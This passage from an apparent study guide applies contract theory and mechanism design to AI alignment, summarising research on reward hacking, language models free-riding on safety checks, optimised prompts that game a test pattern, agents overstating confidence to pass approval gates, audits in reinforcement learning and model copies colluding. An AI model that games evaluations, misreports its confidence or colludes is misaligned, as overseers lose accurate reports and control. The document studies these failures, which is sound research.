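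If the principal can measure both tasks, it can save money by paying a single bonus for success on both. Laffont and Martimort analyse an agent who is indifferent to risk, cannot be fined, and chooses whether to work carefully on each of two tasks. Suppose the tasks are two repairs like the freelancer's in the first section, each with a success rate of 0.8 with care and 0.4 without, and care costs the agent 10 per repair. Separate bonuses of 25 per successful repair cost the firm 40 on average. Paying about 41.7 only if both repairs work costs 26.7 on average. The agent is then indifferent between taking care over both repairs and taking care over neither, and does worse by neglecting just one.

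If the tasks compete strongly for effort, the firm does better to hire two people. Suppose careful work on one repair still costs the freelancer 10, but careful work on both costs 40 because the freelancer gets tired. The freelancer is now most tempted to neglect just one repair, so the firm has to raise the payment for a double success to 93.75, or 60 on average. That is half the 120 that separate bonuses would cost with the same freelancer, but two freelancers doing one repair each would cost only 40.

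### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI. They conclude that any optimised AI agent will put too little effort into the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method. Their premises are five axioms and an assumption about behaviour.

| Premise | Content | Possible objection |
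|---|---|---|
| Several qualities | The principal values N ≥ 2 aspects of the output | Hard to reject |
| Finite evaluation | The evaluation reports K numbers, with K < N | One number can still combine all N qualities correctly |
| Effective optimisation | The agent's effort responds to the evaluation | A model may respond in training and still end up with the right aims |
| Finite resources | The agent has a limited budget of effort | Hard to reject |
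| Interaction between tools | The number of qualities grows at least with the square of the number of tools | The added qualities may matter little |
| Behavioural assumption | The agent gives unmeasured qualities relatively less weight than the principal does | This nearly assumes the conclusion |

The behavioural assumption is that the agent acts as if its weight on quality i were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the quality is measured and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it is not. Here wᵢ is the principal's weight on the quality, rᵢ is the evaluation's weight on it, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the agent follows the evaluation instead of the principal's aims. Each quality also has diminishing returns to effort.

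The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight on each quality to the principal's. This ratio is 1 − λ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. With a fixed budget and diminishing returns, effort moves from qualities with a low ratio to those with a high one. If both the agent's allocation and the first-best allocation give every quality some effort, the unmeasured qualities get less than the first-best amount and the principal ends up worse off.

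The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is. Suppose there are two qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort put into it, and the principal gives both weight 1. The effort budget is 2, and the evaluation measures only one of the qualities, with weight 1. The first best is an even split, worth 2 to the principal.

| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Value to the principal |
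|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.997 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| 0.9 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.55 |

An alignment researcher could accept that every evaluation is finite and still reject the conclusion. Suppose the evaluation reports one number, the principal's own weighted sum of all the qualities. K is then 1, but an agent that maximises the score does exactly what the principal wants. Wang and Huang reply to a similar objection that a single score leaves most directions in the space of qualities uncontrolled. That is true, but a principal whose objective equals the score is indifferent to small movements in those directions. Distortion comes from scores that weight qualities wrongly. Real scores usually do, but because of how people build them, not because evaluations are finite.

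A researcher could also reject the premise that λ is always above zero. Wang and Huang argue that if an agent didn't respond to evaluation, alignment training would be impossible. But a model could respond to its training and come out valuing every quality in the right proportion, which would make λ zero. Nobody has shown how to achieve this reliably, so the premise is reasonable for current models, but not certain. Some effort also improves measured and unmeasured qualities together, as careful reasoning often does. Wang and Huang agree that this reduces the distortion, but argue that some remains.

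In Wang and Huang's model, "equilibrium" means only the agent's best response to a fixed evaluation. The designer makes no choices, whereas Holmström and Milgrom's principal anticipates the distortion and weakens the bonus. If the designer could lower every rᵢ towards zero, the agent's weights would approach the principal's proportions and the distortion would disappear, as it does under flat pay.

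Wang and Huang also propose a distortion index, the agent's weight on a quality divided by the principal's. Developers could estimate it before deployment from the gradients of a reward model. Wang and Huang state that a measured quality with an index below 1 gets too little effort, but it can get too much. If the evaluation's weight in the example is 0.8 and λ is 0.5, the measured quality has an index of 0.9 and gets 1.53 units of effort, when the best amount is 1. The index is useful only for comparing one quality with the others.

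The axiom about tools supports a separate result. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 200 tools create at least 20,100. With ten checks per tool, a developer could cover all 55 but only about a tenth of the 20,100. Wang and Huang conclude that as tools are added, distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with a fixed level of coverage. This conclusion requires the loss to grow as coverage falls, which their main theorem doesn't prove. They suggest testing the prediction by giving one base model more and more tools and measuring qualities that nobody scores. They also conjecture that a capable enough agent would start making its output harder to evaluate, but have only a partial argument for it.

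An earlier paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) states the problem formally. According to Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, it uses the principal-agent framework to study how an AI agent's reward diverges from a human's when the designer underspecifies the agent's reward.

### Free riding in teams

Suppose two agents work on a joint project. Each chooses an effort e at a cost of e²/2, output is the sum of their efforts, and they share it equally. An extra unit of effort earns an agent only half a unit of output, so each stops at e = 1/2. Output is 1, costs total 0.25, and the surplus is 0.75. If each chose e = 1, output would be 2, costs would total 1, and the surplus would be 1. The loss grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten agents sharing equally reach a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

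Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that changing the shares can't fully solve the problem, because efficient effort is not an equilibrium under any rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces. A quick argument uses derivatives to show that an agent chooses the efficient effort only if it keeps all of any extra output. Every agent's share of the next unit would then have to be 1, but the shares can only add up to 1 in total. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, labels this argument a "Fake Proof" because it covers only smooth sharing rules, and a rule could jump at the efficient output.

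Stole's notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) have a short proof that also covers pay rules with jumps. In the two-agent case, suppose one agent cuts its effort from 1 to 1 − δ. Output falls by δ, and the agent saves δ − δ²/2 in effort. Output doesn't reveal which agent cut its effort, so to deter both, the rule must reduce each agent's pay by at least that saving. The two reductions add up to at least 2δ − δ², which is more than δ whenever δ is below 1. But a rule that pays out exactly what the team produces can reduce total pay by only δ.

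The solution is to let someone outside the team keep the output when it falls short of a target. An owner could pay each agent 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If one agent supplies 1 unit of effort, the other's best choice is to do the same, for a net gain of 1/2. Holmström took this as an advantage of firms over partnerships. But the scheme has another equilibrium in which neither agent works, since one agent alone would have to bear a cost of 2 to earn 1. The owner also profits when the team just misses the target, so she may be tempted to make it fail.

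Holmström's result has a few exceptions. If agents choose from a finite list of efforts and each level of output reveals who shirked, the team can fine the shirker and give the money to the others. Legros and Matthews showed that the team in the two-agent example can also get close to the efficient surplus without an owner if one agent randomises its effort and the rule includes large fines. Under Stole's formula, a surplus of 0.99 requires a fine of about 25, more than twelve times the team's efficient output. If agents strongly dislike risk, the team can respond to a shortfall by giving all the output to one member at random. Stole traces this idea to Rasmusen (1987) and to Legros and Matthews.

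The main exception for AI arises when rewards use up none of the developer's resources. She can then credit each agent with the team's entire output, so both agents choose e = 1 and Holmström's restriction doesn't apply. His theorem matters for AI when agents divide something scarce, such as a customer's payment or a shared computing budget.

Comparing agents can also help, but only through the information it provides. In the free 1981 version of the paper, Holmström concludes that competition has no value in itself. If two models face the same tests and nobody knows how hard the tests are, one model's score helps to interpret the other's. But if the luck affecting each score is independent, making rewards depend on the comparison only adds noise.

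Agents often know more about each other's effort than the principal does. The principal could ask each agent to report the other's shirking, but this fails if they agree to keep quiet. Stole discusses work by Itoh showing that side agreements can sometimes help the principal, because agents who see each other's effort can enforce it. Stole attributes the benefit to the agents' ability to observe each other, not to collusion itself.

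### Do language models free-ride?

Like a manager, a language model that supervises others can't fully see what its sub-agents do. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) give three reasons for this in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. Each sub-agent has its own context window, its parameters are hard to interpret, and it may not pass on its reasoning. These limits make hidden action possible, but whether models exploit it is an empirical question.

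Malenfant (2026) tested the question in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* with a text game, usually for two agents. Each agent chooses from several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, by making a query. The query costs k, and the agent making it gives up the chance to earn 0.35 for a task of its own. It can then post a warning before both agents choose. A correct final choice earns 0.15, and the team earns a further reward if both choose correctly.

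One experiment replaced the partner with a script, so that the team succeeded if the model queried and failed if it didn't. Malenfant varied the cost k and the model's share α of the team reward, which totaled 1. Querying always benefited the team, but it benefited the model itself only if α was above 0.35 + k. Each model made 3,015 decisions.

| Model | Query rate when querying loses 0.05 | Query rate when querying gains 0.05 | Average error in the predicted switching point |
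|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 99.8% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 0.030 |

Two other models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5, queried more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 queried in 98% of the cases where querying left it worse off, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. In their visible explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first. The experiment shows that some models closely follow a private incentive when the instructions spell it out, while others accept a loss to help. It doesn't show whether training with a shared reward makes models shirk.

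The models behaved differently when both agents were free to choose, so a model's behaviour in one version of the game is a poor guide to its behaviour in the other. With both free to choose, the pair did better if both queried when the cost was below 0.30, but above 0.15 each agent gained by leaving the work to the other. Sol queried 99% of the time at a cost of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. Opus still queried 46% of the time at 0.30. Both kept cooperating at costs well above the point where a selfish agent would stop, though each figure comes from only 45 episodes. Fable 5, which had been so helpful with a scripted partner, queried only 6% of the time at a cost of 0.15, and its team never succeeded at any cost level.

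Malenfant then used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. Muse's team success rose from 22% to 100%, while its query rate fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions exploited a pattern in the game, in which the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed the pattern, team success dropped to 12.5% and then to zero. This is the multitask problem again, because the score covered the final choices but not the checking that was supposed to lead to them.

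Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, replays episodes with and without the query, and with different hidden options, and rewards a query for the difference it makes. With prompts optimised this way, all five tested models kept querying when the pattern changed. Muse and Opus completed the whole process almost perfectly, but the three smaller open-weight models often failed to use the warnings they received.

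### What to read on tasks and teams

Stole's notes are the best place to start. The section on teams begins on page 16, and the pages between it and the multitask model justify the linear contracts that model uses. The notes also derive the bonus formula and cover restrictions on private activities. They move quickly, so it helps to work through the two-unit example and the two-agent team by hand first. Holmström and Milgrom's own article is also readable, and its first three sections are enough for work on reward hacking.

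Section 5.3 of Laffont and Martimort's free draft (5.2 in print) is better for practising with incentive constraints. Because effort is a yes-or-no choice on each task, a reader can list every way the agent might shirk and check which one matters. The section starts with two tasks that the principal measures equally well, but the important case for alignment is the unmeasured task, so readers should continue to the part on asymmetric tasks (5.3.4 in the draft).

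Bolton and Dewatripont also cover teams. A reading list from MIT OpenCourseWare assigns section 6.2, on several tasks, and section 8.1, on teams, along with most of chapter 4. The rest of chapter 6 can wait because it is mainly about hidden information. Chapter 8 goes on from teams to supervision and collusion, which Stole's notes cover in about a page, so the whole chapter is worth reading for anyone working on AI systems that monitor each other.

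## Hidden information: designing choices that reveal what the agent knows

In the previous two sections, the principal knew what the agent could do and what each action cost it. Often she doesn't, and asking won't help if the agent gains from a false answer. She can instead use what economists call screening, offering a choice of options designed so that each type of agent prefers the one meant for it.

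### A menu for two types

Laffont and Martimort introduce screening with a buyer (the principal) and a supplier (the agent). Suppose each unit costs the supplier either 1 or 2. The supplier knows which, but the buyer considers the two equally likely. To her, q units are worth 4q − q²/2, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A supplier who rejects her offer earns nothing.

If the buyer knew the supplier's unit cost, she would keep buying until her marginal value, 4 − q, fell to that cost. She would buy 3 units from a low-cost supplier and 2 from a high-cost one, and pay exactly what the units cost to make. Her profit would be 4.5 with the low-cost supplier and 2 with the high-cost one, for an average of 3.25.

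If the buyer doesn't know the cost and offers both deals, both types will choose the high-cost deal, because it pays 4 for 2 units that a low-cost supplier can make for 2. To get 3 units from the low-cost type, she has to let it earn at least the 2 it could make by imitating the high-cost type. This raises the price of 3 units from 3 to 5, and her average profit is 2.25.

She does better if she also buys less from the high-cost type. Suppose the deal meant for that type is x units at a price of 2x. A low-cost supplier could take this deal and earn x, so it has to earn x from its own deal as well. This is its information rent, what it earns above its outside option because of what it privately knows. The buyer's average profit is

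½(4.5 − x) + ½(2x − x²/2),

which is highest at x = 1.

| Menu | Low-cost deal | High-cost deal | Rent of low-cost type | Buyer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the cost | 3 units for 3 | 2 units for 4 | 0 | 3.25 |
| Same quantities, cost hidden | 3 units for 5 | 2 units for 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Best menu, cost hidden | 3 units for 4 | 1 unit for 2 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Low-cost type only | 3 units for 3 | None | 0 | 2.25 |

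The buyer cuts the high-cost type's quantity because the low-cost type's rent depends on it. At 2 units, the last bit is worth only what it costs to make, so a small cut loses her almost nothing, while the rent falls by the full amount of the cut. Each further cut loses her more, and at 1 unit the expected loss from cutting further equals the expected saving in rent. She leaves the low-cost type's quantity at 3 because no one wants to imitate that type, including a high-cost supplier, who would lose 2 by supplying 3 units for a payment of 4.

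If low-cost suppliers are more common, the buyer pays the rent more often, so she buys even less from the high-cost type. Once two thirds of suppliers are low-cost, she stops buying from that type altogether.

The rent also depends on timing. If the supplier learns its cost only after signing, the buyer can offer to pay 4 for 3 units or 3 for 2 units. The supplier gains 1 if its cost is low and loses 1 if it is high, and the buyer gets the full 3.25. This works only if the supplier is indifferent to risk and can afford the loss, the same conditions under which hidden action cost the principal nothing.

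If an AI agent can't refuse the work and the developer gives up nothing by rewarding it, the developer has no reason to limit the agent's rent, so this argument for cutting the quantity no longer applies. The constraints on imitation still do. Let q₁ and t₁ be the low-cost type's quantity and payment, and q₂ and t₂ the high-cost type's. Incentive compatibility requires t₁ − q₁ ≥ t₂ − q₂ and t₂ − 2q₂ ≥ t₁ − 2q₁. Adding the two gives q₁ ≥ q₂, whatever the buyer prefers.

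Problems with more types need further techniques, which are in section 3.1 and the appendices to chapter 3 of Laffont and Martimort, and in chapter 2 of each of the other three textbooks.

### The revelation principle

The buyer can't do better than a menu by using a more elaborate mechanism, such as several rounds of haggling. This follows from the revelation principle, under which any outcome that a mechanism reaches in equilibrium can also be reached by one that asks agents to report their types and makes it optimal for them to tell the truth.

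To prove this, suppose a mechanism turns each message m into an outcome g(m), and let m\*(θ) be the message that type θ prefers to send. A second mechanism asks for the agent's type and gives the outcome g(m\*(θ)) to any agent that reports θ. If type θ could gain by reporting θ′ instead, it would prefer g(m\*(θ′)) to g(m\*(θ)). But then it would have sent m\*(θ′) in the original mechanism, which contradicts the choice of m\*(θ). So reporting truthfully is optimal, and every type gets the same outcome as in the original mechanism.

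With two types, the buyer never needs more than two options. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. Allan Gibbard indirectly proved a version of the revelation principle in 1973, and others extended it during the 1970s. Laffont and Martimort trace the principle's name to a 1982 paper by Baron and Myerson.

The proof relies on three assumptions that are easy to miss:

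- **Commitment.** The principal has to keep to the rule after she learns the type. Once a supplier has taken the one-unit deal, the buyer knows its cost is 2, and both could gain from trading a second unit. But if suppliers expect her to buy that unit for 2, a low-cost one can earn 2 by imitating the high-cost type, and it will no longer accept a rent of 1. A developer who promises to tolerate honest answers about a model's preferences, then retrains the model whenever she dislikes one, has the same problem.
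- **Free communication.** Every type can send every message at no cost. Tests and certificates break this assumption, because an agent can't pass a test that is beyond its ability.
- **A chosen equilibrium.** The principle guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. With several agents there may be others, and ruling them out is a separate problem, which returns when both parties know facts that they can't prove to a court.

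### When capability and alignment are the type

Bergemann and colleagues treat an AI agent's capability and preferences as its type, and they drop the assumption that an agent of any type can make any claim. In their model, a more capable agent can pass every test that a less capable one can, but not the reverse, so it can make some claims that the less capable agent can't.

The revelation principle still holds if any agent A that can pass for B can also pass for anything B can pass for. Suppose instead that A can pass for B and B can pass for C, but A can't pass for C. In some mechanism, B might claim to be C and receive C's outcome. A version where every agent reports truthfully would have to give that outcome to anyone who claims to be B. A couldn't get that outcome before, but now it can by claiming to be B, and it may prefer that outcome to its own.

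Their main result on evaluations concerns a task in which the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the AI agent sees the number. The designer wants the action to equal the number, and her loss is the squared difference. The agent prefers an action higher than the number by its bias b, and its capability c is the highest action it can take. The designer pays nothing. She runs a test and then sets a cap on the actions she permits.

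If she knew the agent's type, the best cap would be the lower of 1 − b and c. The cap should equal the average right action in the cases where it binds. A cap of k binds when the right action lies between k − b and 1, and the midpoint of that range equals k when k is 1 − b.

When the type is hidden, caps can't fall as tested capability rises, which is the counterpart of q₁ ≥ q₂ in the buyer's problem. The consequences depend on how bias varies with capability. Suppose a model is equally likely to be weaker (c = 0.8) or stronger (c = 1).

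| | Bias of weaker model | Bias of stronger model | Best caps if she knows the type | Best caps if the type is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Bias rises with capability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.71 for both |

When bias falls with capability, the ideal caps rise with capability, so the designer can use them. When bias rises with capability, the ideal caps fall, and she must use one cap for both types. The average squared error is then 0.047, compared with 0.042 under full information and 0.064 with no cap. In this example, hidden information raises the error by much less than the cap reduces it.

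The designer in this model knows how bias varies with capability, but not which AI system she has. For real AI systems, the relationship between bias and capability is also uncertain, so the result gives researchers a reason to measure it before they decide how much deployment should depend on capability tests.

### Honest bids from several agents

With several agents, one agent's best report may depend on what the others do. In *Lecture Slides*, Holmström (2016) distinguishes a dominant strategy, which is best for an agent whatever the others' types are, from a Bayesian equilibrium strategy, which only has to be best on average given the agent's beliefs about the others.

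The second-price auction meets the stricter standard. Suppose an object is worth v to a bidder and the highest rival bid is h. If v is above h, an honest bid of v wins and earns v − h. Any other winning bid earns the same, because the price is still h, and a losing bid earns nothing. If v is below h, an honest bid loses and earns nothing, but winning would mean paying h for something worth less to her. Honesty is therefore best in every case, so the bidder never has to guess what her rivals will do.

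In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid. With two risk-neutral bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids half her value in equilibrium. By the revelation principle, an auctioneer could ask bidders for their values and bid half of each on their behalf, and honesty would be an equilibrium. But whether honesty was a bidder's best choice would depend on what she expected her rival to report. A bidder with a value of 0.8 who expected her rival to report 0.2 would gain by reporting just over 0.2.

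Requiring honesty to be a dominant strategy restricts how agents can share costs. Börgers proves this in proposition 4.8 for two people deciding whether to pay for something both will use. If the mechanism must also never leave anyone worse off and always collect exactly the cost, each person's contribution has to be fixed in advance, and either person can block the project. For example, if the cost is 10 and each share is 5, two people with values of 4 and 20 won't build it, although it is worth 24 to them together. A Bayesian mechanism can adjust the shares to the reports, but proposition 3.7 shows that, outside trivial cases, it can't always reach the efficient decision while breaking even on average and keeping everyone willing to take part.

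Dominant strategies are useful for AI agents because a designer rarely knows what the agents believe about one another. Robust mechanism design, a later topic, studies what the designer can achieve without that knowledge. But a dominant strategy only guarantees that an agent can't gain by deviating alone. Two copies of a model in a second-price auction could still agree that one of them bids zero so that the other can win at a lower price.

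### Payments for honest forecasts

Sometimes the hidden information is a probability, such as a model's confidence that its code will run. The principal can't see this confidence, but she can later see whether the code ran. A scoring rule gives the agent a score based on its forecast and the result. The rule is strictly proper if the agent maximises its expected score only by reporting the probability it believes.

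The Brier score is minus the squared difference between the forecast r and the result, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that believes success has probability p expects a score of

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is highest at r = p. The squaring matters because if the penalty were the absolute difference between the forecast and the result, an agent that believed 70% would do best by reporting 100%. Machine learning researchers use another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, whenever they train a classifier with cross-entropy loss.

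A scoring rule is a menu of bets, in which each forecast pays one amount for success and another for failure. Börgers's description of incentive-compatible mechanisms therefore applies, with p as the agent's type.

The guarantee fails if the forecast affects anything else the agent cares about. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an agent that reports its confidence before acting and may act only if a gate approves the report. It receives a Brier score and, if approved, an extra reward for acting. With a threshold k and an extra reward of s, measured in the same units as the Brier score, an agent whose true confidence p is below k overstates it whenever

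s > (k − p)².

If k is 0.8 and s is 0.01, every agent with a true confidence between 0.7 and 0.8 reports 0.8. Agents also overstate their confidence under a gradual gate. When s is small, they do so by roughly half of s times the slope of the approval probability.

The principal can still approve the right tasks by anticipating the overstatement. If she wants to approve only tasks with at least a 0.8 chance of success, she sets the threshold at 0.9. Agents with a true confidence of 0.8 or more then report at least 0.9, and those below 0.8 do better by reporting honestly. But some of the approved reports are too high. And if s is more than 0.04, no threshold works, because some agents below 0.8 would be willing to report 1.

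Lovén and colleagues derive their trilemma from this setting. If the best action on some tasks is too risky for an honest report to pass the gate, an agent can't always do all three of choosing the best action, reporting its true confidence and acting without human approval. This theorem is nearly true by definition, since a working gate is supposed to stop honest reports of low confidence. The formula for overstatement is more informative because it shows when an agent gains from misreporting and by how much.

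Their definition of calibration is also stricter than the usual one, because it requires the right confidence on each task. Suppose an agent succeeds 95% of the time on half its tasks and 75% on the other half, and reports 85% for all of them. It would pass a standard calibration check, because 85% of those tasks succeed. But all the tasks would also pass a threshold of 0.8, including the half with a 75% success rate, which should fall below it.

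Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to commit the agent to honest reports and hand the tasks that fail the gate to someone competent. This needs outside enforcement, since the agent would still gain by overstating. Checking past results is also slow. By the paper's bound, about 600 tasks are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.1 with error rates of 5%. The second remedy is to have a separate critic report the confidence and to reward it only for accuracy. The critic then has no reason to overstate, but it also has to know as much about the task as the agent does, which looks like the harder condition to meet for language models.

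### Audits

A principal can also sometimes pay to check a report. Suppose the buyer from the two-type example can investigate any supplier that claims a cost of 2. An investigation that exposes a false claim with probability p costs her p², and she can fine a supplier up to 1 if she catches it lying. With the maximum fine, a low-cost supplier expects to lose p if it pretends to be high-cost, so its rent falls from 1 to 1 − p. The buyer saves p when the supplier is low-cost and spends p² when it is high-cost. Her best choice is p = ½, which raises her average profit from 2.5 to 2.625.

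The buyer never investigates a supplier who claims to have low costs, because nobody gains by making that claim falsely. She also sets the highest fine she can, since a higher fine makes lying less tempting and costs her nothing when nobody lies in equilibrium. But because nobody lies, each investigation looks like a waste of money when the time comes, so she has to commit to it in advance. The lender in the exercise on monitoring couldn't commit, and some borrowers shirked as a result.

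If only the expected fine matters, as in Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime and punishment, a principal can save money by checking rarely and fining heavily. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this in reinforcement learning. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a proxy, a small reward model that stands in imperfectly for quality. Audits replaced the proxy's score on some responses with the average score of two larger reward models. They also fined the model when the proxy's score was much higher than that average. (The paper calls this excess "rent", which is not the same as information rent.)

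Whenever audits carried fines, the planned audit probability multiplied by the fine rate equaled 1. Two AI judges then compared the final model's responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

| Audits | Fine rate | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.666 |
| Random, 2% of responses | 50 | 0.672 |
| Random, 5% | 20 | About 0.71 |
| Random, 20% | 5 | 0.714 |
| Random, 5% | None | 0.680 |
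| Targeted, planned for 5% | 20 | 0.731 |

Frequent mild audits did better than rare severe ones. The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in audit probability (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Becker assumed that offenders know the odds and weigh them. A model in training learns only from the fines it receives, and at a 2% audit probability, a few very large fines dominated the updates. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to this.

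The comparison keeps the expected fine constant but not the number of audits, which is ten times higher when 20% of responses are audited than when 2% are. Most of the improvement had already appeared at 5%. Audits also help by giving the model more accurate scores. At 5%, audits without fines produced about a third of the gain over no audits. Wang and colleagues didn't test audits without fines at 20%, so more accurate scores may explain more of the result there.

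Targeted audits checked responses that the proxy rated much higher than a second proxy from another model family did. They achieved the highest win rate, but they checked 8.2% of responses instead of the planned 5%, and each targeted audit was about as effective as a random one. These results come from one small model, with three training runs for each kind of audit. They are a reason to doubt that rare, heavy penalties work well in training, but they aren't enough evidence to set an audit rate for a frontier model.

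### What to read on hidden information

Chapter 2 of Laffont and Martimort is the best place to start. It solves the two-type problem slowly, with diagrams, and then varies the timing, the agent's attitude to risk and the principal's ability to commit. In the printed numbering, alignment researchers should read sections 2.1 to 2.6, 2.9, 2.11 and 2.12, then 3.1 for more types, 3.5 for limited liability and 3.6 for audits. They can skip the applications to regulation, pricing and taxation.

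Börgers takes longer to reach a worked contract but treats problems with several agents much better. Chapter 2 covers one buyer. Chapter 3 uses Bayesian equilibria to study auctions, shared projects and trade, and chapter 4 returns to the same problems with dominant strategies, so a reader can see what the stricter standard rules out. His list of corrections adds a condition missing from proposition 3.7.

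| Chapters | Strongest on | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Laffont and Martimort 2 and 3 | Two types, timing, commitment, audits | Several agents |
| Börgers 2 to 4 | Auctions and shared projects, Bayesian and dominant strategies | Audits |
| Salanié 2 | A quick route from two types to the continuous case | Several agents, intermediate steps |
| Bolton and Dewatripont 2 and 7 | Economic applications of screening, then trade and auctions | A systematic treatment of dominant strategies |

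Bolton and Dewatripont's two chapters are the natural choice for readers who already own the book for its later parts. Salanié's chapter is good for review, and the exercises after it are worth doing.

None of these chapters teaches scoring rules. Lovén and colleagues rely on a 2007 article by Gneiting and Raftery, which describes all the strictly proper rules and suits readers who know some convex analysis. A good accompanying exercise is to add a reward for approval to the Brier score and find the threshold at which an agent starts to overstate its confidence.

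## Incomplete contracts and facts that no court can verify

Contracts can fail even when both parties know everything that matters, because they work only through written terms that a court can enforce. The theory of incomplete contracts studies what happens in situations the terms don't cover, and especially who should decide in them. Alignment researchers have applied it to reward functions, which also cover only part of what their designers want.

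### Three reasons for a missing term

*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) uses the example of a power plant that builds next to a coal mine and expects to buy pure coal from it for decades. Ten years later, the mine starts delivering coal with a high ash content, which costs less to dig but more to burn. The parties may never have thought of ash. They may have thought of ash and many other impurities, but decided that writing a clause for each wasn't worth the lawyers' fees. Or they may have agreed on "pure coal", and now both managers can see that the coal burns badly but neither can prove it to a judge.

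These cases need different remedies. The parties could add the missing clauses by spending more on lawyers, and they could get the missing proof from a better laboratory. But if nobody has imagined a problem, the most they can do in advance is agree on who will decide how to handle it. A reward designer has the same difficulties. She may fail to foresee an obstacle that a robot will meet, lack the time to specify how it should treat every obstacle, or be unable to write code that detects a bad answer.

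Economists often conflate failing to foresee an event with being unable to prove it in court, though Aghion and Holden (2011) mention the two separately in *Incomplete Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. Many formal models attribute gaps in contracts to poor foresight or drafting costs, yet assume that both sides can predict how much they will eventually gain or lose. This assumption later caused problems for the whole theory.

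### Hold-up and control rights

A fact that no court can verify does not by itself make trade inefficient. Suppose the supplier from the previous section, whose unit cost is 1 or 2, has no contract with the buyer, but both learn the cost before they trade. Laffont and Martimort show that bargaining still produces the efficient quantity, which is 3 units at the lower cost and 2 at the higher. The surplus is then 4.5 or 2, respectively, and the two sides split it equally if they have equal bargaining power.

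A problem called hold-up can arise when one party has to spend money before the bargaining. In the simplest case, suppose the power plant can spend 6 on a boiler designed for this mine's coal. The boiler creates a surplus of 10, so building it would leave the two firms 4 better off in total. But they would negotiate only after the plant had spent the 6, and they would split the 10 equally. The plant would get back only 5, so it doesn't build.

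Now suppose the plant owns the mine. If talks with the mine's manager break down, the plant can replace her and still get 8 from the boiler. Each side gets what it could have had without a deal, plus half of what the deal adds. The plant therefore gets 8 plus half of the remaining 2, or 9, and it builds. It builds only because the 8 depends on the boiler. If the plant could get 8 without building, it would earn 8 by doing nothing and only 3 by building.

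Ownership helps when a contract is incomplete because it gives the owner control rights over whatever the contract leaves open. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of the firm on this idea in 1986, and Hart and John Moore extended it to many assets and owners in 1990.

Giving one party more control leaves the other with less, so control should generally go to the party whose unwritten investment matters more. Suppose the mine's manager could find a way to save 4, at a personal cost of 3. If she owns the mine, she keeps the whole saving and makes the effort. If the plant owns it, the plant can veto her idea until she gives up half the saving. That would leave her with 2, which is less than her cost, so she doesn't make the effort. Ownership by the plant therefore gains 4 from the boiler and loses 1 from the idea, and the plant should own the mine. If her idea saved 12 at a cost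 of 7, half the saving would still be less than her cost, but the loss would be 5, so she should own the mine.

Hart adds two conditions. The contract must be unable to cover the investment itself, or the mine could pay the plant in advance to build. The manager must also be replaceable, because an indispensable one could demand a huge raise whoever owned the mine. The second condition matters for AI developers too, because a developer who owns a model's weights and hardware is like the plant that owns the mine. Ownership protects the developer much less if its business comes to depend on a model it can't replace.

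Some evidence supports the theory. According to an essay on VoxEU, once on-board computers let American trucking firms see how drivers treated their trucks, drivers no longer needed to own the trucks to have a reason to take care of them, and ownership shifted from drivers to firms. Control can also depend on results. Hart cites a study of venture capital contracts in which investors gain control if a start-up does badly and give most of it up if it does very well. A developer who widens a model's permissions as it passes tests uses a similar arrangement.

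### Recovering the missing terms with messages

The plant in the example can't describe future coal, but it can predict that the boiler will create 10 and that bargaining will leave the plant 5. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, object that parties who can forecast their payoffs this well don't need ownership, because they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. Tirole (1999) describes a tension between assuming that parties are rational and assuming that costs stop them from writing contracts.

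In the simplest case, a buyer will want one unit of a good that nobody can describe yet, and the right good will be worth v to her. The contract lets the seller describe a good later, and the buyer either buys it at price v or pays nothing. The seller then has an incentive to offer the right good, and the court never needs to know which good that is.

Harder cases need truthful reports about payoffs. Suppose the buyer and the supplier whose cost is 1 or 2 agree that each will report the cost to a court, which then enforces this table:

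| | Buyer reports 1 | Buyer reports 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier reports 1 | 3 units for 3 | 4 units for 7 |
| Supplier reports 2 | No trade; supplier pays buyer 1 | 2 units for 4 |

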